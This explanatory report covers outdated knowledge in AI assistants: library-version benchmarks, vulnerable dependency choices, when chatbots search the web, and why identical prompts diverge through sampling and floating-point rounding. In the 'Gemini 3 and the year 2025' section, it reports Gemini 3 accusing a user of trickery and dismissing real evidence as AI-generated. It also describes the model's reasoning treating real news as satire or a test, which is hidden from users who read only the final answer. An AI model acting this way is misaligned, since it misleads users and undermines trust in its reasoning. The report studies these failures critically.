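Programmers need code that works with the version of a library their project uses, which may be several years old. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could meet this need across 29 versions of three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy). It divided the functions into stable ones, which stayed the same across versions, and evolving ones, which the developers had added, removed or modified. The models had to fill in missing calls in real code, identify functions from descriptions and recall their parameters, all without tools or extended reasoning.

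GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 on stable functions and 86.1 on evolving ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. The gap was small for old releases and widened towards the newest. How close a release was to the models' cutoffs did not explain the gap. Telling the model which version the project used did not improve scores, but giving it a description of the function raised them by 10 to 20 points. In a further test on PyTorch, extended reasoning raised the scores of three models but did not close the gap.

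A compiler would miss many of these errors. When the models chose the wrong function, it was usually a familiar one that still worked in the requested version. Because the code runs, nothing obvious prompts the programmer or the assistant to check the documentation.

Old versions of whole libraries can be just as hard to notice. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside each library they used. The models tended to choose popular releases that were 9 to 31 months older than their cutoffs. In 37% to 56% of the tasks (46% for GPT-5.4), at least one chosen version had a publicly catalogued security flaw. One model chose version 41.0.3 of an encryption library, which has seven known flaws but installs without any warning.

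In 72% to 91% of cases the flaws were public before the model's cutoff, so newer training data alone would probably not have prevented these choices. Flaws would be less common in ordinary work, because the researchers included only libraries with at least one known flaw, and three quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022, which may have steered models towards old releases. The form of the request also mattered. When Wang and colleagues asked for a separate list of libraries, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6% of them. The researchers filled the gaps with the latest release, and the share of tasks with a flaw fell to 28%.

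Telling a model about a change does not guarantee that it will use the information. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023, including 45 functions that developers had deprecated (marked for removal) or removed. They gave 11 models a short description of each change and asked for example code. The code at least partly adopted the change 75% of the time, but only 43% of those examples ran. With the full documentation, 66% ran. These were mostly small models from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones probably do better, but the results show that what a model learned in training can compete with the information in its context.

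### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known case of this conflict comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who described it in a thread on X. BusinessGhana republished TechCrunch's report on it in full. Google gave Karpathy access to Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it kept replying that the year was 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it replied that he was trying to trick it and that the material was AI-generated, and it listed "dead giveaways" in the images. He then realised that he had not turned on the search tool. Once he turned it on, the model checked the headlines, accepted that the year was 2025 and apologised.

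The training data offers a likely explanation. Any text about late 2025 that the model had seen came from before that date, so it was a forecast, a piece of fiction or a mistake. A prompt that mentions November 2025 therefore resembles fiction more than it resembles news. Bayes' rule shows how strong evidence can then fail to persuade:

$$\text{odds that the news is real} = \text{odds before the evidence} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{fake})}$$

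Suppose the odds that the news is real start at 1 to 1,000, and the articles and images are 50 times likelier if it is real than if it is fake. The odds rise to only 1 to 20, so "fake" is still the better conclusion. Further screenshots from the same person add little evidence, because someone who could forge one could forge more. Results from a search tool can be stronger evidence because the user does not control them. Nobody has shown that Gemini 3 computes anything like this, but its behaviour is consistent with this reasoning.

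Search did not always solve this problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 post by a user of Gemini 3 Pro, describes asking the model who leads the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning suggested that the search results, dated 2026, might be satire. In another example, the prompt gave the current date, and the model's reasoning treated the date as further evidence of a test. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, by the writer of an AI newsletter, describes how the model's reasoning treated a nonfiction draft as a fictional scenario set in 2025. Training a model to be wary of tests or tricks may contribute to this.

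These anecdotes concern one family of models and don't show how often the problem occurs. According to the February post, the final answer was nearly always reasonable. But a user who reads only the answer would not know that the model had treated real news as invented.

### Does slow change make old knowledge safe?

Most professional facts probably stay the same over a year. But the risk of relying on a model that is a year out of date depends on how many important questions involve the facts that did change, and the proportion of such questions can be very different from the proportion of facts that changed.

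Medicine gives a rough idea of the share of facts that change. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected the conclusions of systematic reviews (formal summaries of all the studies on a question) that the Cochrane network published from 2000 to January 2024. Reviewers had revisited 1,535 of the 13,657 distinct questions and changed their verdict on 512, which is 4% of all the questions and 33% of those revisited. The 4% figure is based on treating every question that nobody revisited as unchanged. The 33% figure may be too high because reviewers tend to revisit questions with new evidence. The changes took place over more than two decades, which supports the view that a single year matters little for most medical facts.

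Vladika and colleagues also found that eight older models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the changed questions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce the outdated one a third of the time.

To get from facts to questions, let *f* be the share of facts that have changed, and let people ask about a changed fact *r* times as often as about an unchanged one. The share of questions that turn on a changed fact is

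$$q = \frac{rf}{rf + (1-f)}$$

If 2% of facts have changed and people ask about all facts equally often, 2% of questions will be about changed facts. If people ask about each changed fact ten times as often as each unchanged one, the share rises to 17%. ChatGPT-5.1 got 60% of questions about the amended German provisions wrong. A model with that error rate on all changed facts would give an out-of-date answer to about 1% of all questions in the first case and 10% in the second. Benchmarks made up entirely of changed facts cannot show how often people ask about changed facts relative to unchanged ones.

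In software, *r* is probably below one. Cipollone and colleagues classed 33% to 71% of each library's functions as evolving, but only 15% to 18% of the functions in their real-code test. Still, a program depends on all the functions it uses. If each function has a 15% chance of being evolving, a program that uses ten different functions has an 80% chance of including at least one that is (1 − 0.85<sup>10</sup>), though many of those changes would not affect the program.

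Law changes more often than the slow-change argument implies, but many amendments do not change the answer. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test built from Thai court decisions, reports that up to 67% of the items in legal benchmarks cite law that has since changed. It also reports that when models read the current text instead of the text in force at the time of the decision, the score fell by 0.25 where the law had been amended and by 0.79 where it had been repealed.

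In tax and regulation, *r* is probably well above one, because changes prompt people to ask questions. An accountant who has filed returns for twenty years doesn't need to look up a familiar deadline until it changes, but then has to check it for every client. One outdated fact can therefore make a whole year's returns late.

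## When web search brings an answer up to date, and when it does not

An assistant that can search the web can look up the changed deadline, but to answer correctly this way it must search when it needs to, find a page with the current fact, trust that page over its training, and report the page correctly. If each step succeeds 95% of the time once the steps before it have succeeded, only 81% of answers will be current (0.95<sup>4</sup>). In recent tests, most failures came from not searching or from finding the wrong page. Assistants that had the right page usually used it correctly.

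### Maduro's capture and the search decision

On the morning of 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked four assistants why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. They were the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, a search product that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply: "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture, but Claude and Gemini did not. This version of ChatGPT had a cutoff of September 2024, and *Wired* described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" for models with old training data.

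The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, and old training data alone would have produced the same error both times. The Tow Center therefore inferred that ChatGPT had chosen to search one time but not the other.

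That is plausible, but one answer on each date can't establish it. News coverage had also grown in between, so ChatGPT may have searched on both days and found too little on the first. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that accurate reports already existed when *Wired* asked, and Claude and Gemini handled the question that same morning. But each assistant has its own search system, and OpenAI's may have been slower to pick up the news. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus reports that his own tests a couple of hours later gave correct answers, which he took as a sign that OpenAI had patched the problem. Wider coverage could also explain correct answers that soon, and whether ChatGPT searches may vary from run to run.

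Other reports do little to settle the matter. Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, questioned four assistants around 5 January and found most accurate. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a conversation in which ChatGPT disputed the capture. If that conversation took place long after January, a lack of coverage cannot explain ChatGPT's answer. A proper test would have involved asking the same question many times within an hour and recording which runs included a web search.

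Perplexity's spokesperson gave *Wired* a different reason for the company's error, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to the Tow Center, such a flag can lead a system to use less computing power on a question and fall back on old data. The user would have no way of knowing that this had happened.

The Tow Center also rejected *Wired*'s phrase "expected behavior", arguing that a company that advertises real-time search has a "product defect" if its assistant fails to search on a plain question about current events. The phrase is fair for a model with frozen weights and no search tool, but less so for ChatGPT, which can search. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may" search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. But a question about that morning's news clearly would, and a user cannot predict that the assistant will skip the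 search.

### How often assistants search

Models given the same prompts can differ widely in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to four models through the developer interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok 4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Part of the difference comes from the providers' instructions. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. That is still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140, so the model itself matters more than the instructions.

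These figures don't show how often a model missed a search it needed, because many of the prompts probably required no current information. Searching also did not always improve the answers. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, it averaged 3.50 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 2.81 with search turned off. Claude scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. Language models graded the answers and came within a point of human graders only 67% to 77% of the time, so Claude's small drop may mean little.

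Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, come closer to measuring how often models fail to search when they need to. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which to their knowledge was after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the questions, but Mistral Small searched on only 20%. Mistral Small answered 38 of the 39 questions it searched for correctly, so the search tool worked well when the model used it.

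GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched more often when the question contained a year or a word such as "recent" (98% to 99% of the time) than when it did not (77% to 82%). Most of the models had an instruction to search only for current or obscure facts, which may have made them search less often. An accountant who adds "as of September 2026" to a question about a deadline will probably improve the odds of a search.

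Many requests at work depend on a fact that has changed, without mentioning it. An accountant may ask for a client's work plan for the autumn, and the assistant has to recognise that the plan depends on a filing deadline that may have moved. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests such requests using deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026. It pairs a direct question about each event with an indirect request. For example, one direct question is whether Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who died in March 2026, is alive, and the indirect request is for the names of veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book.

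A model might leave Hoare out by chance, not because it found information about his death. The researchers therefore ran each request three times with search off and kept it only if the model recommended the person every time. For the remaining requests, leaving the person out with search on suggests that the model found information about the death. The table shows the percentage of correct responses about deaths when three of the models used their providers' own search tools.

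| Model | Effort setting | Direct question | Indirect request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Low | 96.0% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 99.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 100% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 99.5% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 100% | 87.5% |

The models could nearly always find the news when asked about it. Phukan and colleagues also ran eight models with a shared search tool that recorded every query. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least three quarters of the failures involving deaths occurred in runs where the model made no searches or only unrelated ones. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 did not search at all on 68% of these requests. Higher effort helped almost entirely because it led models to check.

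The gap was smaller for people who had left office, perhaps because offices change hands routinely and models are more likely to check who holds them. If so, a model may not look up a deadline that has stayed the same for years. The results overstate how often ordinary recommendations go wrong, because the researchers kept only requests where the model reliably named the affected person. They also did not test GPT-6 or the Fable models, which may be more likely to search.

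A ChatGPT user can force a search by choosing Search from the tools menu. This may not be possible in workplace versions, where search depends on workspace settings, permissions and usage limits, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. Searching every time also has a drawback. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones.

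### Finding the right page

The most detailed study of what happens after an assistant searches is a Stanford audit from February 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected the day's reports from six regional BBC News services on 14 consecutive days. A language model turned them into 25 five-option multiple-choice questions per service per day, 2,100 in all. Each question asked for a specific detail, such as a figure or a place. Six chatbots answered every question with search turned on, giving 12,600 responses.

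| Chatbot | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

These scores are high for events reported only hours earlier, and much of the accuracy came from search. Turning search off cut accuracy on the US and Canadian questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. Without it, the models still answered 51% to 61% of those questions correctly, well above the 20% expected from guessing, because much of the day's news concerns people and disputes already covered in their training data.

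Accuracy also varied by language. It was between 88.9% and 91.3% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, but 79.3% in Hindi, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to sort the 1,497 errors by cause. Retrieval failure, where the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, accounted for 38.8%. Source divergence, where it found a page on the same topic with different details, accounted for 32.7%. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot answered 10% after finding an English trade site that put the share at 10% to 12%. All three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the percentages are approximate.

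The sailors example also shows that some of these errors may not be factually wrong. The trade site may have used a different definition or year from the article, whose figure the audit treated as correct. This possibility often matters less in professional work. If an accounting firm's guide from March gives a deadline of 31 October and the tax authority's July notice gives 30 September, only one date will avoid a penalty.

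*Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a Stanford HAI summary for general readers by two of the researchers, lists three caveats. First, multiple-choice options make the task easier. When the team repeated one day's questions without them, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%. Second, BBC News is unusually easy to find on the web, although providers that respect the BBC's restrictions on automated copying are at a disadvantage. Third, every query came from a server in the United States, which may have favoured English pages.

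Two other features of the design limit what the audit shows about changed rules. The questions included the day's date, which probably encouraged the chatbots to search, so the audit is weak evidence of how often they skip a search. Same-day news also has few outdated pages that a search could return instead of the right one, whereas a rule that changed last month may have ten years of them.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tests models on facts that change over time. A later revision reports tests from August 2026 on 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs, such as who runs a certain company. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions and got 61% to 71% of all the questions right. They got none right without searching.

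Kale then examined a sample of the failed searches. Depending on the model, 40% to 53% of the failures came from outdated or otherwise inadequate sources and 39% to 47% from badly worded queries. Only 7% to 16% occurred after the model had found good evidence. The same models scored 85% to 91% when Kale gave them a summary of the top two Google results, so the right pages were not especially hard to find. The models could make at most two searches per question, and an assistant without this limit might do better.

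### Trusting the page over the training

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several older studies that disagree about what a model does when a text it is given contradicts its training. In a 2021 study that swapped a name in a passage, models gave the answer from their training 47% of the time. In a 2024 study, models followed a fluent passage that contradicted their training 96% of the time. The review attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The amount of evidence also matters. In a 2022 study, models given 50 to 100 passages gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

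In 8.2% of the errors in the Stanford audit, the chatbot overrode what its search had found. For Gemini 3 Pro, the model that had earlier denied that the year was 2025, the figure was 21.2%. Gemini 3 Pro made few errors overall, so this happened in only about 1% of its answers.

A model that readily relies on the text it finds is also more likely to repeat old or false information. In another study covered by the review, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that depended on its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it was also given plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge.

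The user's question can mislead a model in the same way. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news, for example by attributing a statistic to the wrong organisation. They also added an option to say there was not enough information. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions did much worse on the altered ones.

| Chatbot | Flagged the false detail | Final answer correct |
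|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The assistants often answered incorrectly even when they noticed the error in the question. A professional with outdated knowledge can easily introduce such an error, for example an accountant who asks how many working days remain before "the 31 October deadline" without knowing that the date has changed. However, the test covered only four days of English-language news, and the researchers designed the questions to mislead, so error rates in everyday use are probably lower.

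Some later tests are more encouraging. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. But in the same week Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several models had repeated false claims both before and after it published corrections. Chatbots may do better with well-known propaganda because a search can find a published rebuttal, while nobody publishes one for an error like a single accountant's mistaken date.

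### Reporting the page correctly

Assistants rarely misread a short fact once they find the right page. Reading errors made up 3.3% of the mistakes in the Stanford audit. Another 1.5% came from dropping or misapplying a qualifier, such as confusing "proposed" with "enacted". That error would be serious in legal or tax work, where a firm might start applying a bill that never passed.

Longer answers leave more room for unsupported statements. Amani and colleagues split answers into individual claims and used language models to compare each claim with the pages the assistant had retrieved. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support on any of those pages and probably came from training. For ChatGPT, these claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. An answer with several links can therefore mix new facts from the web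 with old ones from the model's training.

The links do not always help a reader tell the two apart. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only on pages that the assistant retrieved but did not cite. A reader who followed the links would find no evidence for such a claim, even if it were true and current. The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) found that all eight AI search engines it tested were bad at citing news. Invented web addresses are now rare, though. Amani and colleagues found them in 1% to 2% of citations.

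### How old knowledge looks like inconsistency

When an assistant searches on some runs and not on others, out-of-date knowledge can look like random inconsistency. Suppose it searches on 70% of runs of a question about a changed deadline and is then right 90% of the time. Without a search, it always gives the old deadline. The share of runs that are right is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$$

Now suppose two colleagues each ask once. Either of them could be the one with the right answer, so the chance that one is right and the other wrong is

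$$2 \times 0.63 \times (1 - 0.63) \approx 0.47$$

They will both be right about 40% of the time and both wrong about 14% of the time. Nearly half of these pairs will get conflicting advice, although the model's stored information about the deadline is the same on every run. The next table shows what happens at other search rates.

| Runs that search | Runs that are right | Pairs with one right and one wrong |
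|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 27% | 39% |
| 70% | 63% | 47% |
| 100% | 90% | 18% |

As searches become more common, answers become steadily more current, but consistency falls at first and recovers only when most runs search.

The calculation depends on each run having the same 70% chance of a search. If the assistant instead always searches on 70% of questions about changed facts and never on the other 30%, it will still be right 63% of the time overall, but two colleagues who ask the same question will get one right and one wrong answer only about 13% of the time (0.7 × 0.18). In Kale's tests, GPT-5 searched on 92% of questions and was right on 71%. With that accuracy, up to 41% of pairs of answers to the same question could include one right and one wrong answer, or none could if every question always had the same outcome. Average search rates therefore cannot show how often colleagues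 will get conflicting answers, which has to be measured by running the same question repeatedly.

*Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) repeated 32 consumer questions in German up to ten times each on four AI search services. Only 42.2% of ChatGPT's runs cited any source. The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT tends not to search when a question asks for a definition, so much of the variation may be between questions rather than between runs of the same question. When two runs within 24 hours did cite sources, on average only 32% to 43% of all the sources cited in the pair appeared in both runs, depending on the product area.

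Even when both colleagues' assistants search the web, they can give different answers because they find different pages. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's own AI search tool, found that nearly all variation between runs came from the documents the tool retrieved. Identical sources were retrieved in 41.8% of pairs of runs for questions about large communities and 24.6% for smaller ones, which suggests that answers on specialist subjects may be less stable. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that repeated runs of a GPT model with search switched between yes, no and a mixed answer on 15% to 22% of queries, though some of those questions may have had no settled answer.

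Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the charity asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the models sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

Randomness in the model can cause some differences between colleagues' answers, but others have a fixed cause. One colleague's workspace may not allow search, or may use stored copies of pages, and asking again from the same account will not fix that. If only one of two conflicting answers cites a source, that answer is the better one to check first, though its link may still lead to the guide from March.

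## Why an identical prompt can get different answers

Two colleagues who type the same question can get different answers even when neither assistant searches the web. The best-known cause is that the model draws each token at random from a set of likely ones. The arithmetic on the provider's servers can also vary from run to run, and the assistant may add different text to the question or send it to a different model.

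### How one draw can change a conclusion

Suppose an accountant asks whether a client's new driver is an employee or self-employed for tax purposes, and the model has written "On these facts, the driver is". The likeliest next tokens are "an", which leads to "an employee", with a score of 2.0, and "self", which leads to "self-employed", with a score of 1.8. If every other token scores too low to matter, the probability of "an" at temperature *T* is

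$$p = \frac{e^{2.0/T}}{e^{2.0/T}+e^{1.8/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2/T}}$$

| Temperature | "an employee" | "self-employed" | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 barely helps here because the scores are so close. It helps far more when one token has a clear lead. With a gap of 3 between the scores instead of 0.2, two runs differ 9% of the time at temperature 1 and only 0.5% of the time at 0.5. So a moderately low temperature removes most of the unlikely choices, but runs can still differ when tokens are nearly tied.

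After the draw, the model predicts what usually follows the words already written. The word "employee" tends to be followed by a discussion of the employer's control over hours and routes, while "self-employed" tends to be followed by the points that the driver owns the van and can send a substitute. Either reply would read like a reasoned opinion, and neither would show that the two answers were almost equally likely. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the important draw may come earlier, for example when it picks which fact to examine first.

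The draws are pseudorandom. The software that makes them produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed, so a developer can repeat the draws by fixing the seed. But a seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. If the scores themselves change between runs, the fix has to be made in the server's software.

### Rounding at temperature zero

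Even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw, rounding can make the same prompt produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or with other prompts. Researchers often rely on temperature zero to give identical answers when they test models, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and records separately where the point goes. They round each result to fit, so the order of addition can change the answer. For example, a computer that keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1,234, rounds that to 1,230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

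Language models commonly run in BF16, a compact 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, fewer than computers keep for most purposes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1. In BF16, the total is about 1.008 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it adds each of them to the 1 in turn. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven digits, both orders give the same result.

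A model performs many such additions for every token, and the small differences affect the final scores. They usually don't change which token leads, because it is far ahead. Yuan and colleagues show a case where they did. On one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two scores had shrunk by about 0.125. A shift of that size would reverse a gap of 0.1, but not the gap of 0.2 in the driver example.

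### Why server load changes the output

A provider's server runs many customers' requests through the model in a batch, because this is much faster than running them one at a time. The work runs on graphics chips (GPUs), which have many cores that calculate in parallel. When the batch is large, each core can add a whole sum by itself. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and then adds the subtotals. In the three-digit example, a single core gets 1,230, but if one core holds the 1,230 while another adds the two 4s, the result is 1,240.

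The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and it can change in the middle of a reply as some requests finish and others arrive. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores on a quiet Sunday evening and on Monday morning. The text other customers type doesn't affect the scores. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that only the order of addition changes, and that no data passes from one request to another.

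Software is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result doesn't depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Most software that runs language models lacks this property.

Replies to an identical prompt can vary because the set of requests a server receives varies, and no single customer can see or control that set. A server that received exactly the same set twice would give the same replies both times. Developers used to think that a GPU's cores finished in an unpredictable order and the chip added up their results as they arrived, so the order of addition varied at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, rejects this explanation. Some GPU programs do add results in order of arrival, but the ones that a language model uses to produce text normally do not. Its author, Horace He, multiplied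 the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

Yuan and colleagues give the concurrency account in their paper, and He quotes their sentence as an example of the mistake. The mistake doesn't undermine their measurements, because they changed the batch size and the hardware deliberately.

### One prompt, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. The lab got 80 distinct replies, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time.

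All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct because Queens is part of New York City. Those eight replies account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72. The lab did not report how many versions differed in meaning. Run-to-run consistency, where two wordings of the same fact count as agreement, was probably much higher than 8%.

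The lab then switched to batch-invariant versions of the operations that add up long lists of numbers. These versions add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical, which is good evidence for He's explanation because the change only kept the order of addition constant.

The batch-invariant software made the model slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the standard software.

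A single changed token can alter everything after it. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and then repeated them in changing batches. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they seldom converged again.

### Longer reasoning, more divergence

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so rounding is more likely to change at least one of them. If the chance of a changed token were 1 in 5,000 at each step, a reply of 200 tokens would be unchanged 96% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens only about 14% of the time.

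Yuan and colleagues tested this with two small reasoning models and two small ordinary ones. They ran each at temperature zero on 12 server configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows how much the results varied between configurations, measured by standard deviation, on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest.

| Model | Accuracy in BF16 | Accuracy in FP32 | Length of reply in BF16 |
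|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

With only 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, so even the largest figure amounts to fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first model's accuracy varied by only about one point, although its replies diverged at some stage on more than 90% of the problems. Many of those differences probably didn't change the final answer. Others would have made a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, and such changes partly cancel out in the total score. A test score can therefore stay stable while the answers to individual questions change, which matters at work because a person usually has only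 one question.

In FP32, 2.2% of the replies to the 500 problems diverged. But FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues built a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. The team did not test models with more than 70 billion parameters, though Thinking Machines Lab found the problem in a model more than three times that size.

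Rounding also matters when the temperature is above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several models, GPUs and batch sizes. They varied considerably when a token's probability was between 20% and 80%, and hardly at all when it was close to 0% or 100%. The formula for sampling explains why. With two candidates at a temperature of 1, a small change *d* in the gap between their scores moves the probability by about

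$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,d$$

For a change of 0.125, this comes to about 3 percentage points when *p* is 50%, and about 0.1 points when *p* is 99%. The first figure matches the drop in "know" from 49.75% to 46.64%. A fixed seed repeats the draw, but the token will still change if the draw lands within those 3 points.

Rounding is probably a minor cause of inconsistency for someone using an ordinary chat app. Sampling alone would make two runs differ half the time on the question about the driver. Rounding matters most to developers and researchers who have turned off sampling and expect the answers to stop changing.

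### Deterministic inference and who offers it

Deterministic inference means running a trained model so that the same input always yields the same output. Developers can now do this with an open model on their own machines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes the deterministic mode that the developers of SGLang, a free program for serving models, added in September 2025 using Thinking Machines Lab's method. Over 50 trials, the normal mode produced as many as 18 distinct outputs in one test, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test. The deterministic mode also supports a seed for each request, so a reply can repeat exactly even at a temperature above zero.

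Replies took 34% longer on average with the two faster versions of the deterministic mode. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. Gond and colleagues found that it can also slow down other requests on a shared server. When one of 11 requests needed a deterministic reply, SGLang had to run the whole batch in the slower mode, and output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and rewrites it from the first mismatch. It checks only the replies that customers ask to be deterministic, and it produced 911 tokens a second in the same test.

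*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that batch-invariant code still gives different results on different types of GPU, and that LLM-42 guarantees repeatable output only on one type. A provider with several generations of chips would have to send a customer's request to the same kind every time.

The large commercial providers promise less. In November 2023 OpenAI introduced a seed setting for developers, along with a code that identifies the state of its servers. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) shows five replies to the same request for a short news item about Mars. The replies included four different texts, even though the seed, the server code and the temperature of zero were the same each time. They were much more alike than five written without a seed, but OpenAI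 promised only a "best effort" at consistency. It has since archived the guide, and a user on its developer forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the setting is marked for removal in the older interface and missing from the newer one.

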